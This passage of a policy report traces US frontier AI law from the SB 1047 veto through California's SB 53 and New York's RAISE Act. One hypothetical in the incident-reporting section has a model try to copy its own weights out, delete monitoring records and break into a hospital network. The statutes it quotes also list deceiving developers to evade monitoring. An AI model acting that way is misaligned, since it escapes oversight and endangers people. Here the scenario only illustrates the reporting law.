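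Leading academics were also divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it because she thought it would harm open-source development and university research. The $100 million threshold would have exempted almost any university's own models, but her concern makes more sense for researchers who rely on open models from large companies, which might have stopped releasing them.

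The argument for waiting for Congress looks weaker in hindsight. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Wiener said he would support a federal law but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology. Anthropic also doubted that Congress would act in time, and more than two years later Congress had still not passed a general AI statute.

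### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the date as 21 May. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced on 28 August that the Assembly had passed the amended version by 49 to 15. The Senate gave final approval the next day by 29 to 9, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

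Other counts differ slightly. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave an Assembly vote of 41 to 9, and FastDemocracy's roll call shows 48 votes in favour. California legislators can add or change votes afterwards if the result stays the same, which may explain the differences. The legislature did not try to override the veto. An override would have required two-thirds of each house (54 votes in the Assembly).

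In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he said the state had a role in regulating threats to national security. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

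Newsom thought the bill regulated too few models and too many uses. A law regulating risky uses of any model, much like the one IBM had proposed to Congress in 2023, could have resolved both complaints, but that approach works poorly for general-purpose chatbots.

When he contrasted a model's size with its "actual risks", he also left out part of how the bill worked. The compute threshold determined which developers had to test their models, but whether they could then release a model depended on its risk. If the law's coverage had depended on a measure of actual risk, developers could not have known before training whether it applied to them.

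The complaint about small models was stronger. The Assembly committee itself thought that a model trained with 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, might one day be capable of critical harm, and that models at 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. Its solution was to let the state update the compute threshold each year from 2027, but no agency could lower the $100 million cost threshold. Company A's model would have fallen outside the bill if chip time had cost less than about $1.20 an hour, even though it would have been just as dangerous. Biden's reporting order had covered one kind of small model by setting a much lower threshold for those trained on biological data. California could have added a similar rule and kept the one for large models.

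The blogger thezvi, another supporter of the bill, answered the governor line by line in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* and argued that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. That describes much of the bill but omits its ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risks. Wiener said the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. Biden's order still required companies to report on their largest models, but it did not limit what they could release.

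### The expert report of June 2025

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Li and other academics would study the risks of leading AI models. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that government set up an incident reporting system, and that outside researchers evaluate models with legal protection. It also supported protection for whistleblowers. The group considered training compute useful for setting thresholds but thought policymakers should usually combine it with other measures.

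Li had opposed SB 1047, but her group supported several of the bill's main ideas. The group's evidence also made the danger look more immediate. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the group's finding that companies' own reports showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories".

Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, the narrower bill that Newsom signed in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would use disclosure to put the group's "trust but verify" approach into practice. SB 53 and New York's later law both kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and set a $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties. Legislators responded to the veto mostly by requiring less of developers, and did not return to compulsory audits until 2026. Neither change addressed Newsom's warning about small, specialized models.

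## Repeal of the federal order and the failed moratorium, January to July 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders at once. Developers no longer had to tell the Commerce Department about their largest training runs or the results of their safety tests. Congress had never written that requirement into law, so Trump could end it without a vote.

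Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy. Trump also gave his advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to write an AI action plan. The order placed no duties on developers. The remaining federal oversight consisted of the 2023 pledges, voluntary testing by the AI Safety Institute, and an export rule from Biden's last week in office.

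### Export licences for model weights

The Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025. The rule dealt mainly with advanced chips and capped how many most countries could buy. It also contained the first American export controls on model weights (a model's parameters), according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*.

The rule applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending the weights of such a model to any country required a licence unless an exception applied. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains that officials would presume against granting a licence except for the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan and Britain.

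The exceptions were broad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) exempted companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries, unless they were sending weights to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. It also exempted open-weight models, since anyone could already download them, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they exceeded the compute threshold.

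Suppose an American company had trained a closed model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and no open model was as good. It could have copied the weights to its own data centre in India without a licence, provided it met security conditions. A company headquartered in the United Arab Emirates would have needed a licence to move the same weights to Abu Dhabi, and should have expected a refusal. If another developer then published a stronger open model, the control on the closed one would have lapsed.

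This was a federal licence for frontier models. Unlike the senators' plan of April 2024, it depended on who would hold the weights and how securely, not on a model's safeguards against misuse. An American developer could still have released a dangerous model to the public at home, and could also have avoided the export control by publishing the model's weights.

Companies had until 15 May to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that officials would not enforce it. The department said the requirements would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Several prominent American technology companies had criticized the rule, while others had supported it.

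The announcement did not legally repeal the rule. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's auditing office, found that the rule was still in effect and that the department had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. The decision also held that the refusal to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department formally rescinded the original rule only in November 2026, in a regulation on foreign companies' remote use of American chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

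The administration kept its power to impose export controls after giving up this one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used that power to make Anthropic suspend two newly released models, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The AI Safety Institute was a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. In August 2024 it had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He said "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security and would no longer limit innovators.

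The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave CAISI a new list of tasks that kept the core of the old ones. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries and look for backdoors in the foreign ones. It would represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

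FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, wrote that the office's main role looked "more or less the same". That is fair with respect to testing, since under either name developers could refuse a test and the office could not delay a release over a bad result. The purpose of the tests changed more. The old institute's work could have supplied a future safety law with the standards that the 2023 licensing proposals had lacked. Lutnick wanted CAISI to help industry develop voluntary standards and to oppose regulation elsewhere.

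### The House bans enforcement of state AI laws

With federal duties gone, the states were the most likely source of binding rules. In May 2025 House Republicans tried to stop them with a provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, their main tax and spending bill. The provision would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, as quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, which supported the idea.

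The House made exceptions for laws that treated AI like any other product, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and laws with criminal penalties. California could still have prosecuted a fraud committed with a chatbot. But if the state had passed a new version of SB 1047, its attorney general could not have enforced it until 2035.

The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Members were also voting on tax cuts, Medicaid and much else, so the result is a poor measure of support for the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted yes and could have defeated the bill by voting no, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI provision and would have opposed the bill because of it.

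### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that does not change federal spending or revenue, or changes them only incidentally. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule, and the Senate needs 60 votes to keep a provision that breaks it.

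A simple ban on enforcing state laws was unlikely to survive because it had no direct effect on the federal budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore proposed adding $500 million to BEAD, a federal program that pays states to extend broadband, and requiring states to pause their AI laws if they wanted the money.

It was unclear how much money a state would risk by refusing the moratorium. After the parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied enforcement more explicitly to BEAD funds. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, argued that the revised text probably still put the program's whole $42.5 billion at risk. Divided equally among the fifty states, the new money came to $10 million per state and the whole program to $850 million. Many states could have turned down $10 million to keep their AI laws, but few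 could have given up $850 million, particularly after years of planning how to spend it.

Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Their version of 29 June cut the pause to five years. It also exempted state laws on subjects such as children's online safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness, provided those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

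That proviso weakened the exemptions. A law against AI voice cloning burdens AI more than other technology because it regulates AI. Tennessee would have had to persuade a court that the burden was not disproportionate or risk losing broadband money.

Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She said Congress would have to pass federal protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a national privacy law, before it could justifiably block the states (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *AI Regulation and Federalism*). Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

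The margin exaggerates the opposition. The provision was going to fail once Blackburn withdrew her support, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Many of the 99 senators who voted to remove it still wanted Congress to override state AI laws in some form. But the vote shows that supporters could not keep a Republican majority in favor of a ban without accompanying federal rules, even after halving its duration and adding exemptions.

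### Who took which side

In May, forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the House provision. Gorecki, Chun and Singer (2025), in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, linked the dispute to a rush of state bills on consumer protection, privacy and transparency. In late June, seventeen Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked congressional leaders to drop the ban. Their letter made it harder for Republican senators to dismiss the opposition as a Democratic campaign for regulation.

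Business groups mostly supported the moratorium. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) led a coalition letter to the Senate in June, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, argued for preemption on budget grounds. The American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* presented the start-ups' case for it.

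The largest companies often let these groups speak for them. Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple did not reply when a reporter asked about the moratorium, according to TechCrunch's *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House to free developers from state AI rules if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in a June newspaper article. He thought ten years was far too long for a technology moving so fast, and wanted Congress to require frontier developers to publish their testing policies.

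The Progressive Policy Institute's *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* (2025) took an intermediate position, favouring a narrower moratorium alongside a broad framework of rules on transparency, competition and abusive uses of AI.

### How heavy was the patchwork?

The main argument for the moratorium was that fifty states would create a patchwork of inconsistent rules. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. His figures came from a list the National Conference of State Legislatures had updated on 10 July, around the time of the Senate vote.

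Only about one bill in nine had become law, and bills that fail impose no compliance costs. Ten states had enacted no bills. New York had enacted five of its 131 bills, while North Dakota had enacted ten of its twelve. Texas, North Dakota, Utah, Maryland and Montana accounted for 50 of the 131 new laws nationwide.

Some of these laws also did not regulate companies that build AI. One North Dakota law on the list prohibits people from using an AI-powered robot to stalk or harass someone. No state yet had a safety law for frontier developers in force. New York's legislature had passed one in June, but the governor had not signed it, and California was still debating SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore did not yet face a patchwork of state frontier safety rules. It was reasonable to expect one, since both states enacted such laws by the end of the year, but two similar disclosure laws impose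 far less conflict than fifty different ones would.

The stronger evidence of economic cost concerned regulation other than safety testing. Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber of Commerce cited a projection that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. That law addresses discrimination when companies use AI for important decisions such as hiring. Even if the projection is right, it supports preempting laws like Colorado's, but not laws that require tests of whether AI can help someone make biological weapons.

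The Chamber's coalition had a better argument: one state's rules affect people in all the others. A company that wants to sell a single national product will design it to satisfy the strictest state, so California's rules may shape the chatbot that Texans use. This is a real objection on democratic grounds, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about cost, because a developer that builds one product for the strictest state avoids most of the expense of making fifty versions. The costs multiply only where states have incompatible requirements or each require separate paperwork.

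Emily Peterson-Cassin of Demand Progress, an activist group, told TechCrunch that companies "comply with different state regulations all the time". This argument is more convincing for Google than for a start-up, though the usual compute threshold would exempt most start-ups from a frontier safety law.

### The 600-billion-dollar estimate

Wagener also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He published that figure in November 2025 for a later attempt at preemption, so the Senate did not have it when it debated the moratorium. His estimate during that debate, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), was less than half as large.

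| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra adoption due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra federal tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The contract savings start from $1.3 trillion, roughly what the government would spend on professional services in ten years. In the November version:

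0.15 × 0.20 × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

The 20 per cent is an assumption, and Wagener offered no study of how much state laws reduce the use of AI. The calculation also holds only if preemption leads 20 more workers in every hundred to adopt AI and contractors pass the whole saving on to the government. If 40 in every hundred already used AI and preemption raised that number by a fifth, to 48, the saving would be about $16 billion.

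The tax revenue, which makes up most of the total, has a more serious problem. Wagener began with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. That comes to about $660 billion in that year. He assumed that the government would collect 17.3 per cent of the additional GDP and added up the revenue for each year from 2026.

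But Penn Wharton was estimating the effect of AI, not of preemption. Wagener treated GDP with the whole AI gain as GDP "with federal preemption" and compared it with a baseline that had none of the gain. This assumes that without preemption AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years, though Wagener claimed only that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond 2035. If preemption were responsible for a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be $56 billion.

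Penn Wharton researchers warned that it was too early to project AI's effect on the federal budget, but estimated that AI could reduce deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035, according to Knowledge at Wharton. CCIA attributed more revenue than that to preemption alone, and neither of its estimates subtracted anything for the harm that state laws might prevent. The patchwork of state laws may still have been costly, but nobody had yet measured its cost.

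### A pause with nothing to replace it

The Chamber's coalition presented the moratorium as a way to give Congress time to write national rules, but opponents doubted that Congress would use the time. *A Dangerous Plan to ‘Win’ the AI Race is Circulating*, written by academics for The Washington Post, conceded that state regulation was imperfect but argued that states had protected consumers where the federal government had failed to act. Congress had passed a law in the spring against publishing intimate deepfakes, but nothing on the safety of frontier models.

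None of the federal licensing proposals had come to a vote, which supported doubts that Congress would act. A ten-year pause would also have removed a reason for it to act, because companies that face several state laws have more to gain from a federal one. If the aim was to buy time for legislation, a pause of a year or two, or one that began only when a federal standard took effect, would have worked better.

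### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote. The plan recommended that the federal government keep AI-related funding away from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" laws that did not unduly restrict innovation. Agencies would consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding discretionary AI funding, and the Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI rules interfered with its duties.

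The plan did not define a burdensome law, so a state considering a disclosure rule for frontier developers could not tell whether it would lose federal money. The plan had no legal force, but it revived Cruz's method of tying federal money to state AI laws, without needing a Senate vote. In December 2025 Trump applied that method to part of the same broadband program through Executive Order 14365.

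## The California and New York disclosure laws, 2025

Because the moratorium failed, states remained free to regulate frontier developers, and two did so before the end of 2025. In California, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

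Both laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and keep to it. They set no minimum level of safety for a model. New York's legislature voted in June 2025 to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Hochul got the ban removed in negotiations.

### What SB 53 requires

An early draft of SB 53 would have required a yearly outside audit from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

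SB 53 uses the usual two thresholds. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and it is a large one if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. Later fine-tuning counts towards the operations and affiliates' sales count towards the revenue, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A company apparently has to reach the compute threshold through its own training. In the earlier example, Company B fine-tuned another company's open model with 4 × 10^25 operations. SB 1047 would have made B responsible for the result, but SB 53 probably would not.

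Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. An attack on the power grid in which a criminal directed the model step by step would probably fall outside this definition, although SB 1047 would have covered it.

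Each large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

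Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can put all this in the system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

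Developers use new models themselves, for example to write software, often long before the public can. California therefore requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

**Incident reports.** Every frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

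- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

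### Whistleblowers, penalties and federal standards

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who learned of a danger by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

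Covered employees have substantial protection. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform their directors every quarter.

Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) lists what can lead to a penalty: failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false statement about risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking one's own framework. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a start-up with $300 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold would have to report an incident but would face no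 fine under SB 53 if it didn't.

California's Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. For example, if the Commerce Department issued guidance asking developers to report incidents to it within ten days, and California designated that guidance, a developer that opted in would no longer have to report to the state. But California could fine the developer for missing the ten-day deadline, even if the federal guidance was voluntary.

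This arrangement covers only incident reports, so developers would still need to publish frameworks and transparency reports. It also differs from preemption because California decides which federal standards qualify. Congress could override the whole law, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. SB 53 also preempts city and county rules on catastrophic risk adopted since the start of 2025.

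### New York's bill and the governor's amendments

New York's legislature passed a much stricter bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban and sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

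The June bill also partly addressed Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models. It covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce the abilities of a larger one. A distilled copy of a frontier model would have counted if its training cost more than $5 million, even if it used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

State senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, sponsored the bill with Assembly member Alex Bores. Gounardes (2025) compared AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags. The comparison fits the June version, which required safeguards, better than the final law.

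Hochul signed the June text in December, eight days after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, but only once legislators had agreed to rewrite it. She wrote in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026 and finished passing them on 11 March, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

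The amendments repealed the main text and replaced it with one that copies much of SB 53 word for word. They removed:

- the ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risks, and the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place;
- the duty to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests;
- the attorney general's right to see an almost unredacted safety plan on request;
- court orders as a remedy, and nine-tenths of the maximum penalties;
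- the rule on distilled models.

The amendments to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also created an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office. The statement names the company's main owners and the people who will answer the office's questions. Developers must renew it at least every two years and share the cost of running the office.

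This is close to the "registration" that Altman mentioned to senators in 2023. The office learns who the developers are, but the statute does not let it reject a company because its model is dangerous. A company that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a firm with more than $500 million in revenue, but operating without a statement would also be unlawful.

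| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), June 2025 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Would have been 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million training frontier models | Same as California |
| Safety plan | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it and put it into practice | Same as California, but described "in detail" |
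| Limit on release | None | No release if the risk is unreasonable | None, but developers must file a disclosure statement |
| Incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from learning of the incident or having reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours from a determination or from having reason to believe it occurred |
| Danger to life | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 24 hours |
| Risk from internal use | Summary every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | No regular summary | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
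| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | None |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Federal standards for incident reports | Accepted if at least equivalent | No provision | Accepted if at least equivalent, with copies to the state |

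The first draft of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* had a section on employees' rights, but the version the legislature voted on did not. Other state laws may still protect these employees.

Hochul said the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country’s leading tech states", according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. The law firm Wiley, whose analysis Mondaq reprinted, saw it as another "unique state standard" that added to the patchwork. Hochul has the stronger argument about the most demanding documents. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so a developer can write each one once. New York's extra work is mainly registration, fees and faster incident reports.

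### One incident under both laws

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer is using an unreleased model to write code. The model tries to copy its own weights to an outside server and then deletes the monitoring records that would have revealed the attempt. Although nobody is hurt, the episode is a critical safety incident in both states if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

| Date | Event | New York | California |
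|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 9 a.m. | An engineer notices gaps in the records | No deadline yet | No deadline yet |
| Wednesday 3 March, 3 p.m. | Investigators find that the model deleted them deliberately | 72 hours begin | 15 days begin, on a strict reading |
| Saturday 6 March, 3 p.m. | The investigation continues | Report due | |
| Friday 12 March | The safety committee confirms a critical safety incident | Report six days late if not yet filed | 15 days begin, on a lenient reading |
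| Thursday 18 March | | | Report due, on a strict reading |
| Saturday 27 March | | | Report due, on a lenient reading |

California has two possible deadlines because its statute does not define "discover", a gap noted in Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A company could argue that it discovered the incident only when its committee reached a conclusion. New York prevents this delay by starting its 72-hour clock once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

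If the investigators learn at 10 a.m. on Friday 5 March that the model has also broken into a hospital's network and could shut off life-support equipment, both laws give the developer until 10 a.m. on Saturday to warn an appropriate authority. In New York this warning does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), so the company would have to make two reports that day. It can file a short account first and amend it later.

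The definition of an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. Neither final law would require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt, although a warning could be most useful before anyone uses the stolen model. New York's June bill would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

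### The first year

Most large developers could build on existing work to comply with SB 53. The legislature found that the major companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though some reported too little or inconsistently. Anthropic released a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document. This shows a limit of the law, since a company can make its most ambitious promises outside the document it is legally bound to follow.

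The state was slower to prepare. In February 2026 the Office of Emergency Services still had no official reporting system and listed interim contact details for developers on its website, according to Mondaq. Wiener said that month that it was too early to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

A public dispute over compliance had begun by then. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied the accusation, arguing that its framework required them only if a high-risk model could also work autonomously for long periods.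 The accusation is not a legal finding, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, but the dispute shows that compliance can depend on how a company's own framework is interpreted.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anything about them until 1 January 2027. It will then release only anonymized totals. The attorney general must publish a similar summary of whistleblower reports from the same date. Readers may be able to tell from these figures whether developers use the reporting system, but not which developers kept their promises.

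The RAISE Act had no compliance record in 2026 because its duties had not begun, but New York spent the year preparing to enforce it. In September, Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as the first full-time employee of the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register.

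A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* reported that the state budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the law. If ten developers split a yearly cost of that size equally, each would pay about $1 million, which is also the maximum fine for a first violation.

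### Do developers set their own standard?

Critics argue that disclosure laws let each company decide how safe it has to be. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, but does not require those approaches to be adequate. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, while another promises only to "consider" whether a model gives such help. Both have addressed the subject, but if each then releases such a model, the first has broken the law and the second may not have.

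Supporters reply that the laws make companies' promises legally binding. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue over a broken commitment before anyone has been harmed and without arguing that the company deceived consumers. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it did not prescribe technical methods.

The supporters are right about specific promises, but the law also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. In the example, the careful developer takes on a legal risk that its vaguer competitor avoids. A company that regrets a commitment can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Publication imposes some discipline, since customers, journalists and legislators can see that the company has weakened its policy.

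The penalties are also low. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King called New York's "modest". California's maximum fine per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier, and a lower percentage for larger ones. Under SB 1047, the company in the earlier example could have been fined up to $15 million for a first violation. Neither new law specifies how to count violations, so a developer that repeatedly broke its framework might owe considerably more than the maximum for one violation. Bad publicity and evidence revealed in a lawsuit probably deter the largest companies more than the fine does.

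Enforcement also depends on someone finding out that a company broke its promise. California relies mainly on whistleblowers and the company's own reports, because legislators dropped a requirement for outside compliance audits. Illinois added such a requirement in 2026.

New York has other ways to press for better frameworks. Its law requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", and DIGIT can write rules that demand more information. A new state-backed research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. These reviewers could tell a company that its plan is too vague, but the RAISE Act gives them no power to make the company change a clear plan that permits a dangerous release.

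## Preemption by executive action, December 2025 to autumn 2026

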